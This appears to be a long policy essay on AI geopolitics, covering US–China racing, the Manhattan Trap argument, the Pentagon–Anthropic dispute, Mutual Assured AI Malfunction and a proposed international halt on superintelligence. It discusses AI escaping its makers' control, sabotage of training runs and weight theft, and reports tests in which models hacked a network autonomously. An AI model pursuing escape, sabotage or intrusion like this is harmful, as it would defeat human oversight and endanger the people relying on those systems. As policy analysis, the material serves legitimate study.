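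This offers China something different, since in the third step it would negotiate limits that also bind the United States. But Amodei still wants to preserve the American lead, and the US government has so far refused to slow down. His tone may also discourage China from negotiating. A freelance policy adviser argued in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger". Karpf (2026) objects on domestic grounds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that a company that is winning the race should not set its pace.

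### A joint project that includes rivals

Governments could also build advanced AI together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would jointly support it, share the benefits and ban all other such projects on their territory.

If China were a full member, it would have some control over the AI and a claim on its benefits. It would have little reason to bomb the data centres, because it would partly own them. The members would direct their threats at outsiders and any member caught running a secret project. This form does the most of the three to remove the motive for a preventive attack.

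It also requires the most from its participants. The proposal doesn't address whether governments could be persuaded to accept the moratorium. The data centres would have to be in some country's territory, and that country could seize them in a crisis. Chinese and American engineers working together would learn everything they needed to start again at home, so each government would worry that the other might leave with a working design. The nuclear precedent isn't encouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own and manage dangerous nuclear work, but it meant to keep its own bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

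### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman raise the main objection to any project that leaves rivals outside. They argue that racing to build superintelligence is extremely dangerous if two assumptions made by people who want to race are true. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman adopt these assumptions for their argument and don't try to predict what superintelligence will do.

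For the advantage to be decisive, the AI must be able to undermine a nuclear power's threat to retaliate. A rival watching the project approach completion would therefore see a threat to its existence. It would have to act before the AI was ready, because afterwards, on the racers' own assumption, it could no longer deter an attack. It could target data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman think non-nuclear options might make an attack more likely, because the attacker could hope to keep the war limited.

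A rough calculation, which is not theirs, makes the reasoning easier to follow. Let r be the chance that the project, if left alone, gives its owner dominance, and L the rival's loss if that happens. Let k be the chance that an attack stops the project, w the chance that it leads to nuclear war, and N the rival's loss in such a war. A rival that waits expects to lose rL. One that attacks expects to lose (1 − k)rL + wN, so attacking looks better when

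krL > wN.

Katzke and Futerman treat full-scale American retaliation and an American superintelligence as threats of similar size. On that assumption, a rival would prefer to attack if the project's chance of success, multiplied by the chance that an attack would stop it, exceeded the risk of nuclear war. For example, a rival that gave the project a 50 per cent chance of success, and an attack a 40 per cent chance of stopping it, would prefer to attack if it put the risk of nuclear war below 20 per cent. Governments would probably be more reluctant to attack than this suggests, since the calculation leaves out sanctions, conventional losses and the possibility of talking.

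They consider three ways in which a state might race without running this risk. Its rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. It might keep the project secret, but the energy use, construction, supply chains and movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win. That would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety, yet having that time is one of the main reasons people give for wanting a lead.

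Spying creates a similar difficulty. American spending also benefits China's project if China can steal the results, and China has more reason to attack if it can't. Measures to keep spies out tend to concentrate the American project in a few places, where one strike could do more damage.

The evidence that rivals would attack is thin. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. Players have no cities to lose, so the game is better evidence that people consider attacking than that governments would do it. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. That could happen even if no government decided to bomb a data centre over AI.

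Katzke and Futerman accept that racing can be rational for a state that distrusts its rivals. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, they will go ahead. But they would have no reason to if they reliably knew that China would not build one.

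Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If q is the probability that the other side holds back, the expected payoff is 10q for holding back and 2q + (1 − q) for racing, so a state should hold back whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

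The result depends mostly on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. That payoff is low because a lone racer may still provoke a war, lose control of its AI or see a small group use it to take over the country. If the payoff is W instead, the threshold becomes 1/(11 − W). At W = 9, a state needs even odds that its rival is holding back to justify restraint, and from W = 10 upwards no amount of trust is enough. Someone who thinks the United States could win safely and govern well afterwards is in effect assuming a high W, and on that assumption the argument that racing is a trap doesn't hold.

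### Whether a larger lead or shared benefits would remove the motive

Defenders of the racing strategy can reply that a large enough lead makes an attack pointless. This reasoning underlies Aschenbrenner's deal, which he would offer only when China could see that it had lost. But in the calculation above, a larger lead mainly raises r, the chance that the project succeeds, and so gives the rival more reason to attack. It helps prevent an attack only if it also lowers k, the chance that an attack works. The leader could lower k by spreading its hardware over many protected sites, or by being so far ahead that it could lose half its data centres and still finish first.

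Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, regard an all-out AI race as a serious danger to American security. They recommend instead making the AI ecosystem more resilient, using lessons from the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, to deter conflict and protect American progress. A project that can survive an attack gives rivals less reason to launch one, much as submarine-based missiles discourage a nuclear first strike because they would survive it.

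Nuclear protection for data centres deters attacks by raising w, the risk that an attack leads to nuclear war. It would probably deter a missile strike. It is less likely to deter a cyberattack that ruins a training run, because a rival might not believe a president who threatened to respond with nuclear weapons. The protection is weakest against the kinds of attack that Katzke and Futerman think a rival would find most tempting.

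Sharing the benefits reduces L, what the rival stands to lose. With the figures used earlier, halving L would mean that the rival attacked only if it put the risk of nuclear war below 10 per cent. But the rival has to believe the offer. If superintelligence gives its owner complete dominance, the owner could later break any promise with little to fear, and the rival knows this when deciding whether to attack. The leader could make the offer more credible by giving something up early, such as access to chips, places for foreign inspectors or a vote on how the AI is used. As it gives up more, its national or allied project becomes more like a joint project with the rival.

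All of this assumes that a lead in AI would turn into power over other states. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that a lead in AGI does not automatically become geopolitical power. A model changes what a state can do only after the state puts it to use in its factories, armed forces and economy. Bauschard (2026) raises the same objection to Amodei's account in *The Race to What?*, asking how a marginal advantage on a frontier model becomes military domination and why the account omits manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics.

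China may even have the advantage in putting AI to use. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes Chinese companies deploying "good enough" AI at massive scale while American ones pursue AGI. It reports more than 100 million daily users for ByteDance's Doubao chatbot and more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Wide use helps a country get economic value from AI even if its models are some months behind, though popular chatbots do not give it a way to destroy an enemy's submarines.

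If a lead turns into power slowly, rivals have time to adapt and less reason to panic, which weakens both the Manhattan Trap argument and the case for racing. A pivotal act also becomes harder. Katzke and Futerman agree that gradual progress would let other states keep up. Their argument holds only if AI improves in a sudden leap, and Amodei's account of AI speeding up its own development makes such a leap somewhat more plausible than it was in 2024.

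Governments' beliefs may matter more than which view is right. Stokes, an American strategist, doubts that AGI would automatically confer power, yet he recommends that the US government consider the feasibility of diplomatic, espionage, cyber and "kinetic" (military) measures to stop China from achieving AGI first. He worries that a surprise breakthrough could put China ahead. Katzke and Futerman attribute the same reasoning to America's rivals. His recommendation does not show that Washington would strike, but if careful people there want the option, Chinese planners have probably thought about it too.

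### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A state that leads must be able to direct the laboratories, and a dispute in 2026 suggests how much authority the US government will claim over them. Anthropic's contracts for national security work prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the history given in the appeals court's opinion. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

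On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a 2018 procurement security law. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicted with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation. The ruling still stood on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

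The Pentagon asserted that a supplier may not prohibit lawful uses of its model, and that a supplier that insists on doing so can lose the business of the department and its contractors. But it ordered Claude removed from its own systems, almost the reverse of what Aschenbrenner predicted, and did not seize the model or take over Anthropic. A government that wanted to run a national AI project would need the staff and goodwill of AI companies. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that government overstepping in its dealings with these companies would slow innovation and erode international trust in American technology.

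An American company can evidently refuse the Pentagon, which counts against the Chinese suspicion that the US government can use whatever American laboratories develop. But the company was penalized for refusing, and an appeals court has so far upheld the penalty. Chinese planners would be rash to rely on a company's restrictions lasting through a crisis.

The dispute also bears on a danger that Katzke and Futerman see even in a successful project. A superintelligence that could overpower other states could also overpower the rest of its own country, making a coup much easier for the few people in charge of it. Anthropic had kept its ban on the mass surveillance of Americans as a condition of sale. A national project would have no outside supplier to insist on such a condition, so Congress and the courts would have to impose it on a programme run largely in secret.

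## Mutual deterrence through threats of sabotage

If Congress and the courts cannot see inside a secret national project, rival governments might still restrain it by threatening to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a policy on that threat. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They envisage a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which no rational government would bid for AI dominance. The leading states would then stay roughly level, and superintelligence would arrive later than in a race.

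### Why a rival would fear success as well as failure

Hendrycks and his co-authors think that if an American project built superintelligence and kept it under control, the United States could gain one of two kinds of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it overpower China in most conflicts while leaving China's nuclear deterrent intact, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would defeat the deterrent as well, perhaps by revealing where submarines and mobile launchers are, or through missile defences that stop any missiles that survive a first strike. A superintelligence would speed up all military research, so Chinese planners could not know which weapon to prepare for.

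The project could also lose control of its AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* attributes this danger mainly to an "intelligence recursion", its term for fully autonomous AI research. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if the whole effort went only ten times faster than today's, it would fit a decade of progress into a year. According to the paper, people who ran such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it, and an AI that escaped its American makers would threaten China as much as the United States.

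A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project whether or not the leader can control the AI. The leader could ease the fear of domination by promising to share the benefits or respect other states' sovereignty, but such promises don't help if it cannot control the AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that even the leader's allies would have cause for alarm.

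A rival also could not count on the leader to be careful. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

### From spying to missile strikes

The escalation ladder begins with espionage. Intelligence agencies read a developer's internal messages and break into its employees' phones to learn how far the work has progressed. The next step is covert sabotage, in which agents or hackers steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), cause chips to fail more often, or tamper with a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the developer may mistake sabotage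 for a bug.

If this is not enough, the rival can launch open cyberattacks that delete code or disable a data centre's cooling or power supply. The next step is to physically attack data centres and power plants, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider probably unnecessary. The most severe step is to strike many data centres at once or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney adds that a government could hire criminals to cut cables, assassinate leading researchers, or explode nuclear weapons high above the rival country so that the electromagnetic pulse ruins its electronics. He thinks cyberattacks are by far the most likely choice and nuclear detonations the least.

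The threat is credible, according to the original paper, because large AI projects are hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction.

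### Keeping the standoff stable

*Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges that such a standoff needs upkeep. It proposes that AI powers agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They would tell one another in advance which steps they might take and in what order, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a general war. They would also build data centres far from cities and develop enough ways of disrupting a project through cyberattacks that they never needed missiles.

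Governments would also have to distinguish data centres used in a bid for dominance from those that run chatbots. The paper proposes inspections, possibly by AI systems that could examine a site's code and report only whether it broke the rules. It also suggests joint off-switches, and export controls to keep large numbers of chips away from terrorists and rogue states, which might not respond to threats as a cautious government would.

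Some of these measures are hard to combine with the security that advocates of a national project want. Delaney lists what the United States might do if it preferred MAIM to racing, including stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see into a project and disrupt it without using missiles. If it preferred racing, it would harden its data centres and promise severe retaliation against any saboteur. A president would struggle to defend limiting cybersecurity in Congress, since it means deliberately leaving the country's most valuable technology open to Chinese hackers.

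### A forecast and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* forecasts that states will sabotage a threatening AI project whether or not anyone plans a regime, and argues that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. It also recommends that governments accept this mutual vulnerability and make it safer. Wildeford and Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the paper blurred the forecast with the recommendation, and a defender of the paper conceded in a comment that it could have been clearer.

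Delaney later tested the forecast by breaking it into three premises, with the United States in the lead and China as the potential saboteur. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States has superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60 per cent chance that China will attack in ways that delay American AI by at least six months, and if that also happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives

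0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

These are one analyst's judgements, and some of the uncertainties overlap. For example, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. But the analyst, though sympathetic to the argument, gives the forecast a one in four chance and so does not regard MAIM as the default.

The recommendation could still be right. Delaney points out that this depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a delay would help researchers make AI safe, and how one values a future shared with China compared with one the United States dominates. Someone who thinks safety is nearly hopeless without a long pause might accept even missile strikes on data centres, while someone who mainly fears nuclear winter would not. The forecast could also be right and the recommendation wrong if states attack one another's projects and the attacks escalate.

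### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

Despite their similar names, MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it produces the outcome the saboteur fears. Hendrycks and Khoja agree with this distinction and object to critics who judge one by the standards of the other. They argue that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it.

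That is a fair reply to the complaint that MAIM fails to copy MAD, but prevention has its own requirements, and most are harder to meet than those of retaliation. The rival has to detect the project before it is finished, whereas a nuclear attack is difficult to miss and a submarine crew can respond after the bombs have landed. The two sides also need a shared idea of what would provoke an attack, which they have under MAD because everybody recognises a nuclear explosion.

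The sabotage must also work in time, whereas nuclear retaliation can serve its purpose even if it is late or incomplete. On McNamara's figures, fewer than a fifth of the American alert weapons would have been enough, but disabling a fifth of a country's data centres would probably be only a minor setback. Finally, sabotage has to stay short of nuclear war, a limit that MAD does not have because each side threatens nuclear war.

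### Seeing the project

Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments will struggle to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. Satellites and customs records can help them count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may not show up in either. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent much less than American developers, senior US officials said they were surprised. Progress may also come in bursts, and from any of a dozen or more laboratories. A government that wanted to hide its progress could feed false information to foreign spies.

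Arnold worries that American analysts could either raise a false alarm or miss a real threat. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a surge toward superintelligence, and trigger an attack. Or they might overlook a new model architecture and do nothing until it was too late.

False alarms could be common, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one in fifty of the projects an agency watches is a real bid for superintelligence, and that its analysts flag 90 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 18 real bids and 98 harmless projects, so about five alarms in six would be false. The analysts could demand stronger evidence, but they would then miss more of the real bids.

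Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence. Frightened governments might attack on bad evidence even if MAIM had never been proposed, and the proposals for inspections and regular talks would at least improve the evidence. This is a good defence of the proposals, but it gives less support to the claim that threats of sabotage would deter, because a state that thinks its rivals cannot see its project has little reason to fear that they will attack it in time.

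In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis points out that the proposed remedy also has a problem. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give states leverage to demand inspections, but a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity that it would need the inspections to detect. It would have to threaten other targets, such as data centres with no clear link to dangerous AI, and this would look like blackmail.

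Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to start with ordinary spying and move on to inspections as both sides come to prefer them. That could work if the spies learn enough early on. Chinese spies plausibly could in American laboratories, whose security is poor by most accounts. American spies probably have a harder task in China, although Arnold notes that leading Chinese companies increasingly release their models openly.

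### Drawing a line in gradual progress

Hendrycks's example of a red line is a recursion in which thousands of AIs carry out fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this leaves far too little margin. A company could switch many AI programmers from ordinary software to AI research without building anything new, and some people expect the resulting acceleration to be too fast for a foreign government to identify and stop.

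An earlier line would be hard to place. Developers usually improve many abilities at once, so a model trained to write better software will probably be better at AI research too. Developers also cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be, and they often improve it considerably after the main training run. A state could also approach the line in steps too small for any one of them to seem worth a war, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. If AI already does a growing part of the work of building its successors, as Amodei described in September 2026, then developers have already taken some of these steps, and it would be difficult to say which one should have triggered an attack.

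Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. Rivals could clarify the limits through continuing talks or, if those failed, through small attacks as warnings.

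Ambiguous threats clearly can deter, but they work best when the target can tell roughly how close it is to provoking a response. That is easier in the cyberattack example than in AI research. An attacker who takes down a power grid knows that it has done something drastic, and so does everybody else. A company that raises the share of its research done by AI from 80 to 85 per cent in a month may not think it has done anything provocative, and its government may not know about the increase.

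Abecassis would keep deterrence but set the threshold much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which other governments can observe more easily than research. States would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, since they would be preventing its development altogether rather than policing only the last stage. He compares this with Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Under that proposal, the threat of force would support rules that states had already agreed on.

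### Whether sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. Its engineers could rebuild data centres, move training to other sites or spread it over many. Even a successful attack might only delay the project. Abecassis adds that developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to a saved version when something goes wrong. By his account, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the policy exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed them down without stopping them.

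How reliable would sabotage have to be? Let C be what the leader must still spend to finish its project, V the value it puts on winning, and k the chance that sabotage stops it. If it has nothing else to lose, it will go ahead whenever

(1 − k)V > C.

Sabotage deters a state from continuing an AI project only if k, the probability that the sabotage succeeds, is greater than 1 − C/V, where C is the remaining cost of the project and V is the value of winning. If winning is worth ten times the remaining cost, sabotage has to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time, and if it is worth a hundred times the cost, more than 99 per cent. The required success rate rises as the project nears completion, because the remaining cost falls.

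Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), of the RAND Corporation, reach a similar conclusion without the algebra in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state that gives in to the threat loses its project, and a state that ignores the threat loses about as much if the sabotage works, so it may as well carry on. To change that choice, the saboteur has to threaten some further harm. Abecassis describes this as a move from deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that its attempt will fail, to deterrence by punishment, which threatens enough harm to outweigh the gains even if the attempt succeeds. The punishments are at the top of the escalation ladder, where war is most likely.

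Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even against a state that intends to race regardless. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and it might avoid the riskiest methods if those were the most likely to provoke an attack. If it fortified its project and refused all talks, its rivals would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite lax security at most laboratories and AI hardware supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years.

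These are reasonable arguments that sabotage can slow a project. But they don't support the original claim that a state must assume its rivals will disable the project before it nears completion, and the "assured" in MAIM depends on that claim. The formula also leaves out factors that would make deterrence easier, including the leader's own fear of losing control and politicians' reluctance to lose an enormous investment.

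Recent tests suggest that breaking into a network, at least, is becoming much easier. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a simulated company network, the hardest it had built, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took a little over five hours and used about $50 of computing.

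The conditions favoured the attacker because the models ran with their cyber safeguards off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* records large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol in a separate test of real software and hardware, but no success on the hardest class of challenge. A frontier laboratory would also have people and AI systems watching for intruders, and anyone who got in would still have to do damage that the staff could not undo within days.

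AISI's result therefore supports the lower part of the ladder, especially espionage, more than it supports the claim that hackers could halt a project. The successful models are also American. If the state with the best AI also has the best hackers and defenders, sabotage will be easiest for the leader, but MAIM depends on it being easy for the state that is behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* that future projects may use so many AIs to find and fix their own weaknesses that cyberattacks stop working. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect better algorithms and hardware to eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, so even a successful regime would be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that it lasts for some years, until states can move to something more stable.

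### Whether the threats make war more likely

The RAND critics' most serious objection is that MAIM would be unstable. Mazarr, one of these critics, quotes their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Each side would search the other's AI work for signs of danger with near-paranoid intensity, knowing the other was doing the same. Arnold describes how this could escalate. A state that expects an attack on its own project has a reason to attack first, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to attack even earlier.

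Mazarr also thinks the threat lacks credibility, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A country might not need to hit them all, since the most advanced training takes place at far fewer sites, but it would have to know which sites to hit.

The target of sabotage can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same policy as evidence that vague threats work. If they are right, the policy should also deter China from an overt cyberattack on an American data centre and its power supply, and such attacks are one of the main steps on their escalation ladder.

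MAIM's proponents respond to the charge that it is destabilising by arguing that the danger exists anyway. They say that a state racing toward dominance threatens everyone else, so threatening to sabotage it is self-defence, and that critics blame MAIM for tensions that superintelligence creates. They also argue that agreed steps and inspections would make sabotage more predictable than unplanned attacks. This is persuasive if governments will be tempted to attack in any case, as they sometimes have been over nuclear programmes, but much less so if they are not yet considering it, because a public doctrine of sabotage might lead them to do so.

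Mazarr believes they are not. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across different fields, with no moment at which one state could dominate the rest. He therefore proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI and make their own projects better able to survive an attack, which is nearly the reverse of MAIM. Like Frelinger and Mueller, he favours resilience, which he considers closer than MAIM to the real logic of MAD.

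Much of this disagreement depends on how suddenly AI will improve. If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, a state that is somewhat behind can wait, and threats of sabotage add danger for little benefit. If AI instead begins to improve itself rapidly, a state might break its promise not to attack after the first alarming intelligence report, and a well-protected project would frighten its rivals more than a vulnerable one.

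In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support deterrence more cautiously. They say it could prevent a race and buy time for safety research, but it also raises the risk of nuclear escalation, for instance if a government fires missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes a secret training run is under way there. MAIM works only if the leaders on both sides already believe in it, and there may always be some who haven't heard of it or don't accept it. Racing also raises the risk of nuclear escalation, and they say they cannot determine which raises it more. Nobody else in this debate has shown how to make that comparison, which would require estimating how often frightened states would attack with and without a deterrence doctrine.

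### A suspected recursion with six weeks to act

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* introduced the strategy through a scenario about how Washington might respond if Beijing were on the verge of AI that improves itself. Since the United States has more computing power, it is at least as likely that Beijing would have to respond to an American breakthrough. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, Chinese spies read messages suggesting that an American company has handed nearly all its research to AIs, and that its models are improving faster every week. Analysts in Beijing think there is a 60 per cent chance that the AIs really are improving themselves. If they are, the analysts expect the American lead to become decisive in six weeks.

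More spying is the obvious first step. It carries little risk and might show that the company has only automated some routine programming. But two weeks of it would use up a third of the available time.

Covert sabotage could begin meanwhile. Say that each operation takes the Chinese hackers three weeks to prepare and costs the project two weeks of work. In every three weeks the company then makes one week of progress, so six weeks of work takes eighteen. In general, if the project needs T weeks, each operation takes a weeks, and each costs the project d weeks, the project finishes after

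Ta / (a − d) weeks,

provided that d is smaller than a. If each operation costs the company only one week, it finishes in nine. If each costs it three weeks or more, it never finishes. The company will close each gap in its security as it finds it, so later operations will probably take longer to prepare and do less harm. This is much like what Abecassis saw in the exercises, where sabotage slowed the projects down without stopping them.

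Up to this point, the escalation ladder has worked as intended. Beijing has gained perhaps three months without killing anyone, but it has not yet deterred anyone either. Hendrycks and Khoja want early attacks to serve as warnings, which an attack can't do if the company mistakes it for a software bug. Beijing therefore has to tell Washington what it did and what it will do next, which reveals that Beijing has people or software inside the company.

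Suppose Beijing does this, then shuts down the cooling at two data centres to show it is serious. This is the most hopeful moment in the example, because the White House may not have known how far the company had gone and may be frightened too. It could order a pause and let inspectors check one narrow question, whether AIs are designing the next model without human direction. China would have to accept the same check on its own laboratories. But the project is already running, so the Chinese threat has become compellence, and an American president would have to back down after a foreign attack on American soil.

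If the president refuses, Beijing has to decide whether to use missiles. If it fears American dominance as much as nuclear war, as the earlier calculation about the Manhattan Trap assumed, it should attack when the chance that the recursion is real, multiplied by the chance that the attack stops it, is greater than the risk of nuclear war. If the recursion has a 60 per cent chance of being real, a cyberattack with a 30 per cent chance of stopping the project gives 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 per cent, well above a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war. A missile strike with a 50 per cent chance of stopping it gives 30 per cent, so Beijing should hold back if the strike carries a 40 per cent risk of nuclear war. An American government that understands that the missile strike is too dangerous for Beijing, and that the cyberattack will probably fail, can continue the project.

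Better intelligence does not necessarily make this safer. If Chinese analysts become 90 per cent sure that the recursion is real, the score for a missile strike rises to 0.45, enough to favour attacking. If they find that the company was only automating routine work, they can call off the missiles, but by then China may already have attacked American data centres over a misunderstanding, leaving Washington to decide how to respond.

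The ladder gives the two governments a few months to make a deal, and whether they can use that time depends largely on what they prepared beforehand. Inspectors are unlikely to settle the question in eighteen weeks if they have never visited a data centre and nobody has written the rules they would work under.

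## A verified international agreement to stop short of superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI (2025) try to write such rules in advance. They propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of more capable general AI, for decades if necessary, and inspect each other's data centres to verify it. The agreement would establish by consent the threshold that Abecassis proposed when criticising MAIM, which is the manufacture and concentration of chips.

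### Why a halt would remove a reason to attack

A government that fears a rival's superintelligence has a reason to attack before the rival finishes, but that reason disappears if nobody is close to building one. In the earlier calculation about the Manhattan Trap, a rival that gave the project a 50 per cent chance of success preferred to attack if it put the risk of nuclear war below 20 per cent. If an agreement reduces the chance of success to 2 per cent, which is the chance that the other side is cheating and will get away with it, the threshold falls in proportion, to 0.8 per cent. Few governments would think the risk of nuclear war from bombing a nuclear power's data centres was that low.

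A promise not to build superintelligence is also easier to trust than a promise to share it, because a government would have to break the first promise while its rivals' nuclear deterrents still work.

Few people argue for a halt mainly on this ground. Scher and colleagues want one because they expect a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, though they add that a halt would also reduce the danger of geopolitical instability, and that people who don't share their main fear might support it for other reasons. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, gives war more prominence. It warns that states might take military action against anyone trying to build superintelligence, and presents the agreement as a way to avoid this. But the states in that account fear an AI that nobody controls. Katzke and Futerman instead make the argument about domination, and think restraint is the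 best choice for a state that can be confident its rival is holding back too.

A halt would not resolve any of the other disputes between Washington and Beijing, including the one over Taiwan. The 2 per cent in the calculation is an assumption, and whether governments could believe a figure that low depends on what the agreement forbids and how well inspectors could verify compliance.

### Limits on compute, chips and research

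The United States and China would be the only initial members of the agreement's Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A technical body would do the daily work, and each of the two governments would also run its own verification effort. Scher and colleagues start with these two countries because they host most frontier AI development, but they want every country to join. They estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

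The central limits apply to the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are prohibited. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Further training of existing models is limited to 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 existing models that had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers had released many of these for anyone to download, so governments couldn't stop people from using them but might stop large modifications.

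These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times what the agreement would allow. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They also wanted room for error. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and companies could keep running the models they already have.

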